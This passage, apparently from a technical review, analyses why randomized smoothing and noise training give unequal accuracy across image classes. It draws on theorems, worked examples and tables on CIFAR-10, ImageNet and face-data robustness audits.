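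If a region is exactly a cone, its tip retreats by a distance proportional to σ. In high dimensions, nearly all of the noise is perpendicular to the cone's axis and has length close to σ√d. A cone with half-angle θ extends a·tan θ to each side of the axis at depth a below the tip, so an input on the axis keeps its label only if its depth is at least about σ√d/tan θ. For CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.25, the tip retreats by about 13.9 for a half-angle of 45° and about 2.4 for a half-angle of 80°. Both distances exceed the largest certifiable radius.

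Narrow cones also get looser certificates. In a 25-dimensional example, Mohapatra and colleagues compare the certified radius of an input on the cone's axis with its actual distance to the side of the cone. At the best noise level for each cone, the certified radius is 84% of that distance when θ is 80° and 49% when θ is 10°.

These theorems describe regions, but accuracy depends on where the images lie within them. If a class's test images lie deep inside its region, smoothing could remove most of the region and still classify all of them correctly. Mohapatra and colleagues acknowledge that they use the mismatch between the regions before and after smoothing as a stand-in for lost accuracy. They do not measure the shape of the "cat" or "ship" region in a real network, so the explanation that cats do badly because their region is compact is an inference from the accuracies.

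### Smoothing networks trained without noise

The main experimental support comes from networks that Cohen and colleagues had trained only on clean images. Mohapatra and colleagues smoothed these networks and calculated the accuracy of each class, so any gap between classes cannot come from noise in training. The table lists class accuracies, in per cent, from lowest to highest.

| Data | σ | Lowest | 25th percentile | Median | 75th percentile | Highest |
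|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0 | 78 | 88 | 91 | 93 | 96 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.12 | 0 | 8 | 15 | 24 | 100 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 72 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 98 |
| ImageNet | 0 | 14 | 66 | 78 | 88 | 100 |
| ImageNet | 0.12 | 0 | 36 | 52 | 66 | 96 |
| ImageNet | 0.25 | 0 | 2 | 10 | 20 | 82 |
| ImageNet | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 56 |

Before smoothing, the best and worst CIFAR-10 classes are 18 points apart. At least three quarters of the classes score 0% at both σ = 0.25 and σ = 0.50, while one class scores 98% at σ = 0.50. On ImageNet at σ = 0.50, at least three quarters of the 1,000 classes score 0% and the best scores 56%.

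Shrinking would produce this pattern. If one class's region surrounds the others, a large enough cloud of noise around any image falls mostly in that region. The smoothed classifier then gives nearly every image the same label, which is correct for one class and wrong for the rest. The experiment also shows that a network's fairly even class accuracies can become extremely uneven with no change to its weights, which is strong evidence that smoothing at prediction can create a disparity.

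### Geometry or unfamiliar images

The same networks might fail for a simpler reason. Noisy images are unfamiliar to a network trained only on clean ones, so it could give them all the same label regardless of the shape of the classes in the data.

Networks trained on clean images collapse in this way even without smoothing. Geirhos, Janssen and colleagues (2017), in *Comparing deep neural networks against humans*, tested three standard ImageNet networks and human observers on photographs from 16 categories with added noise. A small amount of noise reduced the accuracy of the best network, VGG-16, from 90% to 44%, but reduced human accuracy only from 81% to 75%. Under strong noise, two of the networks classified almost every image as "bottle". The favoured category usually differed between networks and between types of distortion, and it did not match how often the categories appeared in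 the training data.

If compact classes lost because of the shape of the data, separately trained networks should mostly favour the same class. If the favoured class is an accident of how a network handles images unlike any it has seen, it should vary from network to network, as Geirhos and colleagues found. Mohapatra and colleagues do not name the class that scored 98%, so their table does not show which explanation is right. Repeating the experiment on several separately trained CIFAR-10 networks and recording the favoured class each time would test this directly.

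Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found across eight datasets that a network's output often drifts toward a constant as its inputs become less like the training data. The constant is close to the best guess the network could make without seeing the input. On a balanced set such as CIFAR-10, that guess is equal confidence in every class, so a tiny remaining difference would decide the label. Many noisy images could then get the same label, even with barely more confidence in it than in the others. That label would win the vote almost unanimously, because the vote counts only labels, regardless of confidence.

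Most of this bias disappears when the inputs look familiar to the network. In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (2018), networks trained on distorted images spread their answers almost evenly over the 16 categories, even under conditions where they were often wrong. *Denoised Smoothing* (Salman, Sun and colleagues, 2020) kept a CIFAR-10 network trained on clean images unchanged and put a second network in front of it to remove the noise from each copy. This denoiser raised the smoothed classifier's accuracy from about 10%, which is chance level, to 72%, and its certified accuracy at radius 0.25 from 7% to 56%. The original network could evidently still recognise the classes once its inputs were denoised.

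The denoiser experiment is consistent with the geometric argument. A denoiser and a network together form a new base classifier with different decision regions, and the smoothed label still depends only on those regions. Formally, a network that labels all noisy images "bottle" has a very large "bottle" region. But the experiment does undermine generalizing from clean-trained networks to smoothed classifiers as a whole. Clean training does not optimize a network's decisions on noisy images, so those decisions are weak evidence about networks trained on noise. As the measured gaps showed, noise-trained networks keep accuracy on most classes well above 0% at σ = 0.25 and σ = 0.50.

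### The claimed limit near σ = 0.71

Mohapatra and colleagues also derive a noise level beyond which smoothing should fail for real images. Pixel values normally run from 0 to 1, so all images lie in a d-dimensional cube, which fits inside a ball of radius √d/2. Setting R = √d/2 and c = 2 in the vanishing theorem gives σ = 1/√2, or about 0.707, for any d. They conclude that if a class's decision region lies within the volume spanned by the training images, smoothing cannot certify any input in that region at σ = 0.708 or above.

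The exact calculation gives a stricter limit. In high dimensions, a ball of radius √d/2 vanishes at about σ = 0.50. On CIFAR-10, such a ball cannot get even one tenth of the vote when σ is above 0.51.

Noise-trained classifiers go well beyond this limit. In Mohapatra and colleagues' own measurements, the worst CIFAR-10 class still has an accuracy of 20.8% at σ = 1.00, and the best class still has 41.0% at σ = 3.00. On ImageNet, a classifier from Cohen and colleagues at σ = 1.00 labels 44% of images correctly and certifies 12% at a radius of 3.0. The proof is sound, so its assumption must be false for these networks. At σ = 1.00, the region of every CIFAR-10 class must extend outside the ball that contains all images. The region of a class that survives at σ = 3.00 must be too large to fit in any ball with a radius below about 160, which is nearly six times the radius of the ball around the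 images.

The regions need not stop at the edge of the data, because a network labels every point in the input space, including points with pixel values below 0 or above 1. Noise training also supplies labelled examples far outside the cube of valid pixel values. At σ = 1.00, a noisy CIFAR-10 image lies about 55 from its original, while the distance from the centre of the cube to a corner is only 27.7.

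Theory suggests that these outer regions are unbounded. Tahmassebpur, Bhuiyan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural networks become centroid classifiers when trained on heavily corrupted inputs*, analyse very wide fully connected networks trained on inputs with so much noise that almost no signal remains. To a first approximation, such a network averages the clean training images of each class and gives a new input the label of the average it most resembles. Ten class averages in 3,072 dimensions normally divide the space into ten unbounded regions with flat boundaries, so the theorem on bounded regions would not apply.

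Shrinking would also be much milder for such a classifier, because its label depends only on the directions in which the class averages differ. Ten averages differ in at most nine directions, so noise in the other 3,063 has no effect on the vote. At σ = 0.25, the noise that affects the vote has a length of about 0.75, compared with 13.9 for the full noise. The cone theorem also does not apply, because each region contains entire straight lines and no cone narrower than a half-space can contain one.

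Some classes' regions would still shrink near the points where several regions meet. Suppose three class averages form a triangle with angles of 30°, 60° and 90°. Their regions are wedges of 150°, 120° and 90°. An input at the meeting point gets 42%, 33% and 25% of its votes from the three classes, so the class with the widest wedge wins there and its region expands into the others. The class at the sharpest corner of the triangle, whose average is farthest from the other two, has the widest wedge and expands the most.

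Tahmassebpur and colleagues tested the approximation on small greyscale images such as handwritten digits, and found that their formula agreed well with networks of ordinary width. CIFAR-10 classifiers are deep convolutional networks, and at σ = 0.25 the noisy images still contain plenty of signal. The regions of these classifiers probably lie somewhere between the simple wedges and the compact shapes in the theorems, so how much they shrink at ordinary noise levels remains uncertain.

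## The view that training on noise favours some classes

The networks that collapsed onto a single label in the previous section were trained without noise. In practice, developers train the base classifier on noisy images, and Mohapatra and colleagues argue that this training introduces its own bias. Noise spreads each training example over the space around it, so examples of different classes start to overlap. The classifier can give only one label at each point in the overlap, and the labels that are correct for the most noisy copies can misclassify one class's inputs as another. More data or longer training would not help, because those labels are already the most accurate ones for the noisy data.

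### A class lost to a perfect fit

Mohapatra and colleagues illustrate this with data at three points on a line. Class 1 makes up half of the data and sits at 0. Class 2 has a main group close by, at −a, and a small far group at ka, which holds a fraction ε of all the data. With ε = 0.02, k = 30 and a = 1/31, the main group holds 48% of the data and sits at −0.032, and the far group holds 2% and sits at 0.968. The classes share no points, so a classifier trained on clean data can label everything correctly.

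Now train with noise of σ = 0.25, nearly eight times the distance between class 1 and the main group of class 2. The noisy copies of these two groups overlap almost completely. At each position x, the best classifier returns the class whose noisy copies are denser there, so it returns class 1 when

0.50·exp(−x²/2σ²) > 0.48·exp(−(x + 0.032)²/2σ²) + 0.02·exp(−(x − 0.968)²/2σ²)

Solving this numerically gives class 1 the interval from −0.095 to 0.616. The interval includes the main group of class 2 because class 1 has 50% of the data and that group has 48%.

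Smoothing this classifier at the same noise level gives:

| Group | Position | Share of all data | Noisy copies that get label 1 | Smoothed label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class 1 | 0 | 50% | 64% | 1 (right) |
| Class 2, main group | −0.032 | 48% | 59% | 1 (wrong) |
| Class 2, far group | 0.968 | 2% | 8% | 2 (right) |

The smoothed classifier's accuracy is 100% on class 1 and 4% on class 2. The main group of class 2 is also certified for the wrong label, with a radius of about 0.06. On single noisy copies, the base classifier is right 64% of the time for class 1 and 43% for class 2. The majority vote widens this gap from 21 points to 96.

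In this example, shrinking from smoothing alone would have hurt class 1, whereas noise training hurts class 2. Suppose a classifier trained on clean data puts its boundaries halfway between neighbouring points, so that class 1 gets the interval from −0.016 to 0.484. Smoothing at σ = 0.50 then leaves class 1 with only 35% of the votes at its own position, and every input gets label 2. With noise training at σ = 0.50 followed by the same smoothing, class 1 again scores 100% and class 2 scores 4%.

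Whether images behave like this depends on how hard they are to tell apart once noise is added. Along the line joining two images, the noise has a standard deviation of σ, however many pixels the images have. A classifier that only had to tell apart two known images at distance D would mislabel a noisy copy with probability Φ(−D/2σ). Two CIFAR-10 images that differ by 0.05 in every coordinate lie about 2.8 apart. At σ = 0.25 this probability is below one in 50 million, so noise would hardly confuse a fixed collection of images.

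The confusion comes from having to label new images. A noisy photograph of a cat may be compatible with many images of cats and dogs that the network has never seen, and nobody knows the best classifier for the full population of noisy images. The three-point example proves that a perfect fit to noisy data can come at the expense of a class, but it does not show whether this happens to "cat" in CIFAR-10.

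### The conditions in the theorems

Mohapatra and colleagues prove two general results about this layout. Theorem 1 replaces the three points with three Gaussian clusters. If

k > 1/(2ε) − 1

then the decision region of class 1 grows in proportion to the square of the training noise level, and the gap between the class accuracies is large when the noise is large. The condition has a simple meaning. It holds exactly when the far group is distant enough to pull the average position of class 2 past class 1, to the opposite side from its own main group. For ε = 0.02 the limit is k = 24, so the worked example meets it.

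Theorem 2 returns to the three points and puts a number on the gap. It requires

k > e²/ε − 1

and a training noise level of at least

a·√( k(k + 1) / (2 ln(2ε(k + 1)) − 2k/(k + 2)) )

Under these conditions, the main group of class 2 is classified as class 1. The theorem gives the gap as 1 − ε, but it should be 1 − 2ε. The far group is a fraction ε of all the data, and class 2 is half of the data, so the far group is a fraction 2ε of class 2. With ε = 0.02, the gap is 96 percentage points.

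Theorem 2's conditions are far stricter than necessary. For ε = 0.02, the theorem requires k above about 368, but in the worked example class 2 is lost at k = 30. If the far group is too distant to matter near 0, the main group is lost once σ exceeds roughly a/(2√ε), which is 0.11 in the worked example. With k = 400 and the data scaled to a total width of 1, the theorem requires a noise level of about 0.53, but direct calculation shows the failure starting at about 0.009.

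Mohapatra and colleagues describe two extensions. In the first, with c classes, total accuracy is barely above 1/c, the level of random guessing. In the second, training on noise leaves the best classifier unchanged, but the vote still lowers its accuracy at high noise. This case is part of the shrinking argument and shows that the two mechanisms can act separately.

### Why the training loss can prefer the worse classifier

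The smoothed classifier in the three-point example could have been right on every input. Noise training missed that solution because it optimises something other than the smoothed classifier's accuracy, and Cohen and colleagues' reasoning for noise training shows where the two goals differ.

The training goal is a high log-probability that the base classifier labels noisy copies correctly. A count of right and wrong labels has no useful gradient for training, so the network's confidence in the correct class, q, a number between 0 and 1, replaces it. The goal becomes log E[q], the logarithm of the average confidence over the noise. The cross-entropy loss on noisy images uses E[log q], the average of the logarithm. By Jensen's inequality, E[log q] is never larger than log E[q], so reducing the loss raises a lower limit on the goal, but the goal may stay well short of its best value.

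The difference can reverse the ranking of two networks. Suppose an image has two possible classes, and network A gives the correct one a confidence of 0.99 on 60% of noisy copies and 0.01 on the rest, while network B gives it 0.45 on every copy. The majority vote is then right for A and wrong for B. But the training loss is 1.85 for A and 0.80 for B, so training favours B. If the loss used the logarithm of the average confidence, A would have the lower loss, at 0.51 against 0.80.

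Cross-entropy penalises confident mistakes so heavily that a network can lower its loss by spreading probability across classes for any image whose noisy copies look like another class. A class with many such images is likely to lose more votes than necessary.

The same reversal occurs in the three-point example. If the base classifier gave class 1 the interval from −0.02 to 0.60, it would label 53.3% of all noisy copies correctly, against 53.4% for the noise-trained classifier. After smoothing, the majority vote would be correct for all three groups, by about 52% to 48% for the two close ones, and accuracy would be 100% for both classes. The smoothed version of the noise-trained classifier is right on 52% of the data. The alternative is also better by the goal that Cohen and colleagues started from, with an average log-probability of −0.634 against −0.657. Training with cross-entropy still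 selects the noise-trained classifier, because it labels 0.1 percentage points more of the noisy copies correctly.

The alternative's certified radii would be only about 0.015 for the two close groups. No classifier could do much better, since the groups are 0.032 apart.

### More noisy copies per image

Standard noise training draws one noisy copy of each image at each step, so it estimates the average loss over all possible noise only crudely. If this crude estimate caused the gap between classes, averaging over more copies should close it. Mohapatra and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with 1, 10, 25 and 50 copies per image. The table gives the lowest and highest class accuracy of the smoothed classifier, in per cent.

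| Noise level σ | 1 copy | 10 copies | 25 copies | 50 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 67 to 94 | 76 to 96 | 78 to 96 | 68 to 97 |
| 0.25 | 55 to 90 | 68 to 92 | 65 to 93 | 48 to 84 |
| 0.50 | 46 to 84 | 51 to 84 | 52 to 81 | 0 to 87 |
| 1.00 | 22 to 73 | 28 to 74 | 27 to 72 | 3 to 64 |

With 10 or 25 copies, the worst class gains between 5 and 13 points at every noise level, and the best class moves by at most 3. Mohapatra and colleagues report a spread of up to 4.8 points in worst-class accuracy for standard training, so the gains of 5 and 6 points at σ = 0.50 and σ = 1.00 are small by themselves. But the worst class improves in all eight comparisons, so some real benefit is likely.

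Most of the gap remains, including 45 points at σ = 1.00 with 25 copies, as the mismatch of objectives would suggest. Extra copies give a better estimate of the average loss, but the smoothed classifier depends on the average prediction, so fitting the training loss more closely does not remove the mismatch.

With 50 copies per image, the worst class does worse than with 25 at all four noise levels, and at σ = 0.50 it falls from 52% to 0%. One unlucky run is unlikely to explain all four declines. Mohapatra and colleagues see a more fundamental problem in how noise training works, but the estimate of the loss changes little between 25 and 50 copies, so a flaw in the loss should show up gradually. A training schedule that works well with one copy per image but badly with 50 would better explain a sudden collapse. The 50-copy results are therefore weak evidence against noise training itself.

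### Noise training compared with none

Training on noise greatly improves scores for the weakest classes, even if it favours others. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.25, at least three quarters of the classes score 0% without it, and the worst class scores 55% with it.

Mohapatra and colleagues accept this and explain it geometrically. A compact class has more of its examples near its boundary than a spread-out class, so noise pushes more of its noisy copies outwards and the trained network assigns it a larger region. This offsets part of the region it will lose in the vote. They add that the two effects do not cancel exactly, and that at high noise the expansion can be too large, so that some compact classes dominate all the others.

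If overshoot were common, a class that does poorly at low noise should be among those that do well at high noise. The CIFAR-10 measurements show no such reversal, since "cat" comes last at both low and high noise, and also in the unsmoothed network of Xu and colleagues. For "cat", noise training appears to be an incomplete remedy rather than the cause of the problem.

*Analyzing Accuracy Loss in Randomized Smoothing Defenses* (2020) identifies a different drawback of training on noise, proving that it leaves a network with fewer possible ways to label the training data. The smoothed classifier becomes more robust but less expressive, and its accuracy on new data moves closer to its accuracy on the training set. Experiments with random labels suggest that both effects come from noise training rather than the vote. The analysis concerns overall accuracy, so it does not identify which classes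 lose accuracy when the network has fewer options.

### Which data gain from noise training

In *Understanding Noise-Augmented Training for Randomized Smoothing*, Pal and Sulam (2023) give a more exact account of when noise training helps. They study two classes, 0 and 1, and use separate noise levels, α for training and β for the vote. They assume that training finds the best possible classifier for whatever data it is given. They measure excess risk, the error rate of the smoothed classifier minus that of the best unsmoothed classifier. This measure counts wrong labels on unperturbed inputs and does not include certified radii.

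Pal and Sulam's analysis depends on the interference distance, which is the distance between separate regions of class 1 surrounded by class 0. If the regions are far apart, each one shrinks as though it were alone, first through noise training and again through the vote. Pal and Sulam prove this for ball-shaped regions, with noise drawn uniformly from a ball and regions farther apart than the reach of either the training noise or the smoothing noise. For such data, any amount of noise training increases the error of the smoothed classifier.

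When a class occupies separate regions that are close together, training on noise can cause the classifier to assign the gaps between them to that class. In a one-dimensional example, the inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 0.5. Points from 0 to 0.2 and from 0.3 to 0.5 belong to class 1, while the gap between them and everything outside the data range belong to class 0.

1. Train on clean data, then smooth with noise drawn evenly from an interval of width 0.9. Class 1 covers a total length of 0.4, so it never gets more than 44% of the votes, and every input gets label 0. Accuracy is 20%.
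2. Train with noise of width 0.25. Around the middle of the gap, 60% of the noisy copies now come from class 1, so the network gives label 1 to the whole range from 0 to 0.5.
3. Smooth the noise-trained network with the same noise of width 0.9. Class 1 now covers a length of 0.5 and gets up to 56% of the votes, so every input gets label 1. Accuracy is 80%.

Noise training clearly lowers overall error here, but it also reverses which class is misclassified. Class 0 goes from 100% error to 0%, and class 1 from 0% to 100%. Pal and Sulam do not measure accuracy by class, but their example supports the claim that noise training determines which class does worse. It also shows why a developer who looks only at overall error would welcome the change.

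They also prove an upper bound on the excess risk for data of any shape within a bounded space, and the bound rises with both noise levels. The bound is uninformative for images because it counts a region only if the region contains a ball larger than the combined shrinkage from training and voting. On CIFAR-10 with α = β = 0.25, that radius is about 27.7, but the largest ball that fits inside the cube of valid pixel values has a radius of 0.5.

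Pal and Sulam first generated artificial data by scattering discs of radius 10 at random over a square with sides of 100. Noise training never helped when the discs lay at least 3 apart, but with smaller separations it helped once the voting noise was strong enough. They then trained networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 at many values of α between 0 and 1 and smoothed each at many values of β. For every β, some noise in training was better than none. From the similarity between the real and artificial curves, they infer that real images have a small interference distance, which they have no efficient way to measure directly.

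Pal and Sulam found that the best α often differed from β, whereas Cohen and colleagues held the voting noise at 0.50 and found that certified accuracy was highest with equal training noise. The results need not conflict, because Pal and Sulam counted correct labels and ignored the radius. Neither experiment breaks down the results by class, so it is unknown whether an unequal setting would help "cat". If training on noise does determine which class does worst, a search over α with the voting noise held fixed should change which class that is. The search would require little beyond the training runs.

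### Later training methods

Researchers have proposed many training methods beyond plain noise training since 2019, but the effect of these methods on individual classes is poorly documented. In 2025, Jin and colleagues described the worst-class certified robustness of smoothed classifiers as unexplored. The gap is partly due to how researchers usually report progress. Sun and colleagues found ten papers from leading conferences between 2020 and 2024 that customised the base model and claimed a new best result. Eight reported average certified radius, and seven based their claim on it without improving certified accuracy at every radius.

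The comparison by Jin and colleagues includes one later method, SmoothAdv, which trains on noisy images that an attack has also perturbed to fool the smoothed classifier. They certified 50 CIFAR-10 test images per class for a network trained with noise alone and a SmoothAdv network. The figures are certified accuracy in per cent, overall and for the worst class.

| Noise level σ | Radius | Plain: overall | Plain: worst | SmoothAdv: overall | SmoothAdv: worst |
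|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 0.12 | 71.4 | 38 | 75.4 | 46 |
| 0.12 | 0.25 | 58.6 | 26 | 69.0 | 26 |
| 0.25 | 0.12 | 68.0 | 42 | 69.4 | 42 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 60.0 | 32 | 63.4 | 36 |
| 0.25 | 0.50 | 42.8 | 20 | 50.0 | 22 |
| 0.50 | 0.12 | 59.4 | 36 | 59.6 | 26 |
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 54.6 | 26 | 54.0 | 24 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 41.4 | 14 | 45.4 | 12 |
| 0.50 | 1.00 | 23.4 | 2 | 31.0 | 2 |

At σ = 0.12 and σ = 0.25, SmoothAdv raises overall certified accuracy by up to 10 points, and the worst class gains 0 to 8. At σ = 0.50, overall accuracy rises by 4.0 points at radius 0.50 and 7.6 at radius 1.00, but the worst class gains nothing at any radius. Its largest loss, from 36% to 26%, is five images and could be due to chance, since each score has a standard error of about 7 points. The table better supports a weaker claim, that large overall gains at high noise do not reach the worst class.

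The relative influence of easy and hard images under these methods fits that pattern. Sun and colleagues used the average gradient size for each image to measure how strongly it affects the network's weights during training. They defined hard images as those whose p_A is below one half. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.50, the gradient for an easy image was 0.45 times as large as for a hard one under plain noise training. The ratio was 0.78 for Consistency, 0.99 for SmoothMix, 1.00 for SmoothAdv and 4.28 for CAT-RS.

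Plain noise training therefore gives hard images more weight than any of the four later methods. Since hard images are much more common in classes such as "cat", plain noise training is probably also the least biased of the five methods against those classes, even though its loss differs from the smoothed classifier's. The later methods come closer to optimising the certified radius, and this seems to have favoured the classes that were already easy.

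## The view that the data and the model set the gaps

In the clean-trained network of Xu and colleagues, "cat" and "dog" had the highest error even without smoothing. A third explanation for the gaps is that some groups of inputs lie closer to the decision boundary than others, because of how the data are distributed and which boundary the network has learned, and that smoothing mostly exposes this difference. If this is right, a better choice of noise would do little to improve results for "cat", and developers would have to change the data or the network instead.

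### Robustness bias

*Fairness Through Robustness* (Nanda, Dooley and colleagues, 2020) defines robustness bias as a classifier having some group whose members lie significantly closer to or farther from its decision boundary than everyone else. The group can be a class or a set of people who share an attribute such as race or gender. Without robustness bias, an attacker who can change an image by at most a fixed amount gains nothing by targeting one group over another.

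To measure the bias for a group P, they draw a curve:

I_P(τ) = the share of inputs in P that the classifier labels correctly and that lie farther than τ from the boundary

This equals the group's accuracy at τ = 0 and falls as τ grows. If certified radii replace the distances, it is the group's certified accuracy at radius τ.

Two decision boundaries with the same accuracy can differ in robustness bias. Nanda and colleagues illustrate this with a set of round points and crosses and two boundaries that both classify every point correctly. One boundary has 70% of the round points and 30% of the crosses within distance τ of it, while the other has 30% of each. The data are identical, so the difference must come from the learned boundary.

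They also reduce each curve to a score, which is the area under the group's curve minus the area under the curve for everyone else, divided by the area for everyone else. A negative score means the group is less robust. Mislabelled inputs count as zero in the area, as they do in the average certified radius.

The score therefore depends on accuracy as well as distance from the boundary. Suppose a network correctly labels 90% of group A and 60% of group B, and the correctly labelled members of each group lie 0.5 from the boundary on average. The areas are 0.45 and 0.30, so group B scores −0.33 relative to A only because of its lower accuracy.

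### Estimating the distance from both sides

Nobody can compute the exact distance to the boundary of a deep network, so Nanda and colleagues bound it from above and below. For the upper bound, they use two attacks, DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner, which look for a nearby image that gets a different label. The boundary must lie between the original image and the one the attack finds, so the distance between them is an upper bound. The certified radius is the lower bound.

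They checked both estimates on multinomial logistic regression, whose flat boundaries let them calculate every distance. They compared 151 groups across five data sets, of which about 130 are object classes from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Each attack gave the score the correct sign for 125 groups (83%), and smoothing did so for 101 (67%). Guessing would be right for about 75, so the smoothing estimate does better than chance, but it gets the direction of the bias wrong for one group in three.

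Smoothing's errors also vary more. The difference between the exact and the estimated score has a standard deviation of about 0.44 for smoothing and about 0.25 for the attacks.

The number of classes may be part of the reason. With many classes, noisy copies of an input are more likely to receive several different labels, which shrinks the certificate even when the input is not close to the boundary. The results for neural networks fit this explanation. The table gives the percentage of comparisons in which smoothing and each attack agreed on the direction of the bias.

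| Data | Classes | DeepFool | Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|
| UTKFace | 5 | 74 | 73 |
| Adience | 8 | 83 | 80 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 75 | 77 |
| CIFAR-100, grouped | 20 | 66 | 67 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 54 | 54 |

With 100 classes, agreement is hardly better than chance. The two attacks agreed with each other in 94% of comparisons.

### The audit of face data

UTKFace and Adience are data sets of face photographs, and the networks predicted the age group of the person in each photograph. The UTKFace labels also record gender and one of five racial or ethnic categories. Nanda and colleagues tested five standard image networks, pre-trained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on each data set, and a smaller network trained from scratch.

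On UTKFace, the group labelled "black" and the age class 40–60 tended to be less robust in every network, while the group labelled "asian" and the age class 0–15 were more robust. The attacks and the smoothing certificates gave broadly similar results. In one example, a perturbation of L2 length 0.5 changed the predicted age group for a Black woman but not for a white man. The simple regression model was also biased against the "black" group but showed no gender bias.

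For other groups, the bias varied with the network. The age classes 15–25 and 60+ were more robust than average in some networks and less robust in others, and even where the networks agreed on the direction, the size of the bias varied widely. Nanda and colleagues conclude that robustness bias depends on both the data and the learned model. When they added a penalty on the gap to the training objective, the distance curves for groups such as "cat" in CIFAR-10 moved closer together. The images were the same, so the data alone do not determine the size of a gap.

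Five of the six networks had the same ImageNet pre-training, which weakens the agreement across networks as evidence that the face data sets the gaps. Nanda and colleagues found that these five already had robustness biases after a single pass through the face data, and that the biases could persist to the end of training. The network trained from scratch had almost none at that stage, but it was still guessing nearly at random, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of pre-training. Once fully trained, that network also had low robustness for the "black" group, so ImageNet is unlikely to be the only cause.

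Age differences could also explain the racial gap. If photographs labelled "asian" include more small children, who belong to the most robust age class, the whole group will look more robust. Comparing racial groups within each age class would show whether age explains the gap.

Nanda and colleagues caution that the race and gender labels force complex social identities into a few categories. They also consider predicting age from a face a flawed task, and use it only to show that robustness can be unequal. They warn against relying on the comparison between attacks and certificates, because smoothing modifies the network before measuring it. Nanda and colleagues trained their networks with standard stochastic gradient descent, and Mohapatra and colleagues found that networks trained without noise can give nearly every image the same label once smoothed. To the extent that this happened here,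 the certificates would favour whichever group most often has that label.

### Other audits of groups of people

Later audits of disparities between groups of people mostly measure something other than certified radii. The closest to smoothing is *Robustness Disparities in Face Detection* (Dooley, Wei and colleagues, 2022). It applied 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise, blur and snow, at five strengths to 66,662 photographs from four data sets. This produced five million images, on which it ran three commercial and three academic face detectors. It treated each detector's output on the clean photograph as correct and measured how much the corruption changed it. A smoothing certificate depends on a similar quantity, the share of noisy copies of an input that keep the same label.

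Corruption changed the output more for the oldest people than for the middle-aged in every data set and detector. All six detectors were less stable for darker-skinned people in the one data set with skin-type labels, although that difference disappeared in dimly lit images. Masculine-presenting people were worse off in 19 of 24 combinations of detector and data set, the reverse of what Dooley and colleagues had expected from earlier face recognition audits. They did not investigate causes, but the six detectors came from different developers and shared most of these patterns, so an accident of one network is unlikely to explain them.

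The 2021 paper *Certifying Robustness to Programmable Data Bias in Decision Trees* certifies predictions for groups of people, but against a different threat. Its certificates guarantee that a prediction would stay the same if some of the training labels were wrong. On COMPAS, a data set of criminal defendants, the share of predictions certified was highest for white women and lowest for Black men and women. The paper attributes this disparity to the data set. But the ranking depended heavily on the assumed kind of error. When the certificate allowed only for under-policing or under-conviction of white people, the differences nearly vanished and Black men became the most robust group.

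In medical imaging, audits usually compare diagnostic performance between groups. According to *Addressing fairness issues in deep learning-based medical image analysis*, a systematic review, most such audits find significant disparities, and a comparison of ten methods for reducing them on nine data sets found none that beat the baseline with statistical significance. *Responsible artificial intelligence in medical imaging*, another review, describes a system for outlining skin lesions that was markedly less accurate on dark skin. Neither review describes certified radii for patient groups.

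*Differences between human and machine perception in medical diagnosis* compares how robust radiologists and neural networks are to perturbed images, separately for microcalcifications (tiny calcium deposits) and soft tissue lesions. Pooling these subgroups would have wrongly suggested that radiologists and networks are about equally robust.

In *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget*, Rivas and Frank (2026) tested whether training for robustness widens a gap between groups. They trained two small models to predict income and compared how often each predicted a high income for men and for women. Attacks widened that difference, and adversarial training removed 85.7% of the widening for one model and 89.5% for the other. When they also penalised unequal prediction rates, the rates moved closer together, but the difference in how often the models recognised men and women who did have high incomes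 changed sign. An auditor's conclusion about a gap can therefore depend on the measure they pick.

### Adversarial training and the hard classes

On images, adversarial training has usually widened the gaps between classes. *GF-Score* (2026), a method for auditing the certified robustness of each class in an existing model, credits Benz and colleagues with first documenting differences of more than 30 points in accuracy under attack. Xu and colleagues found a gap of 48 points. They trained one CIFAR-10 network normally and one adversarially, against perturbations of up to 8/255 in every pixel value. The table gives error rates in per cent, with the mean of all ten classes in the last row.

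| Class | Clean images, normal training | Clean images, adversarial training | Attacked images, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 11.3 | 34.8 | 82.7 |
| dog | 10.0 | 26.9 | 66.4 |
| ship | 3.5 | 6.4 | 40.8 |
| car | 1.8 | 6.1 | 34.3 |
| all classes | 5.8 | 16.2 | 55.3 |

The normally trained network mislabelled every attacked image in every class. Adversarial training raised accuracy on attacked images from zero to 66% for "car" but only to 17% for "cat". It also lowered accuracy on clean images by 4 points for "car" and 24 points for "cat". In a separate experiment with randomized smoothing, the same classes did better and the same ones did worse.

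*Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) lists three causes that researchers have proposed for such disparities: differences in the distribution of features between groups, differences in how hard the classes are, and biased representations from pre-training. All three belong to the data or the model. Xu and colleagues raise a simpler possibility. Adversarial training makes a network less accurate overall, and the wider gap may just result from this lower accuracy when some classes are harder than others.

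The paper's figures fit this view better than the paper suggests. On CIFAR-10, mean clean error rose by a factor of 2.8. If every class's error had risen by that factor, the gap between the best and worst class would have grown from 9.5 points to 26.7, and the measured gap is 28.7. For a second, larger network, the same calculation predicts a gap of 21.1 points, and the measured gap is 21.3. On SVHN, a data set of photographed house numbers, it predicts 9.0 points, but the measured gap is 13.6. Most of the increase in the gap on CIFAR-10 could therefore come from errors growing in proportion, while on SVHN the hardest digits lost more accuracy than proportional growth would explain.

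### Two Gaussian classes

Xu and colleagues answer their question with an example in which the gap grows while the average error hardly changes. Two equally common classes have Gaussian distributions in the plane. The spread-out class has mean (2, 2) and variance 2 in each coordinate, and the compact class has mean (−2, −2) and variance 1.

The best linear boundary is perpendicular to the line through the two means, so only its position t on that line matters. Measured from the midpoint, with positive values toward the spread-out class, the means lie at ±2√2, or about ±2.83. The error rates are

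spread-out class: Φ((t − 2√2)/√2)

compact class: Φ(−(t + 2√2))

Average error is lowest where the two densities along the line are equal, at t = −0.40.

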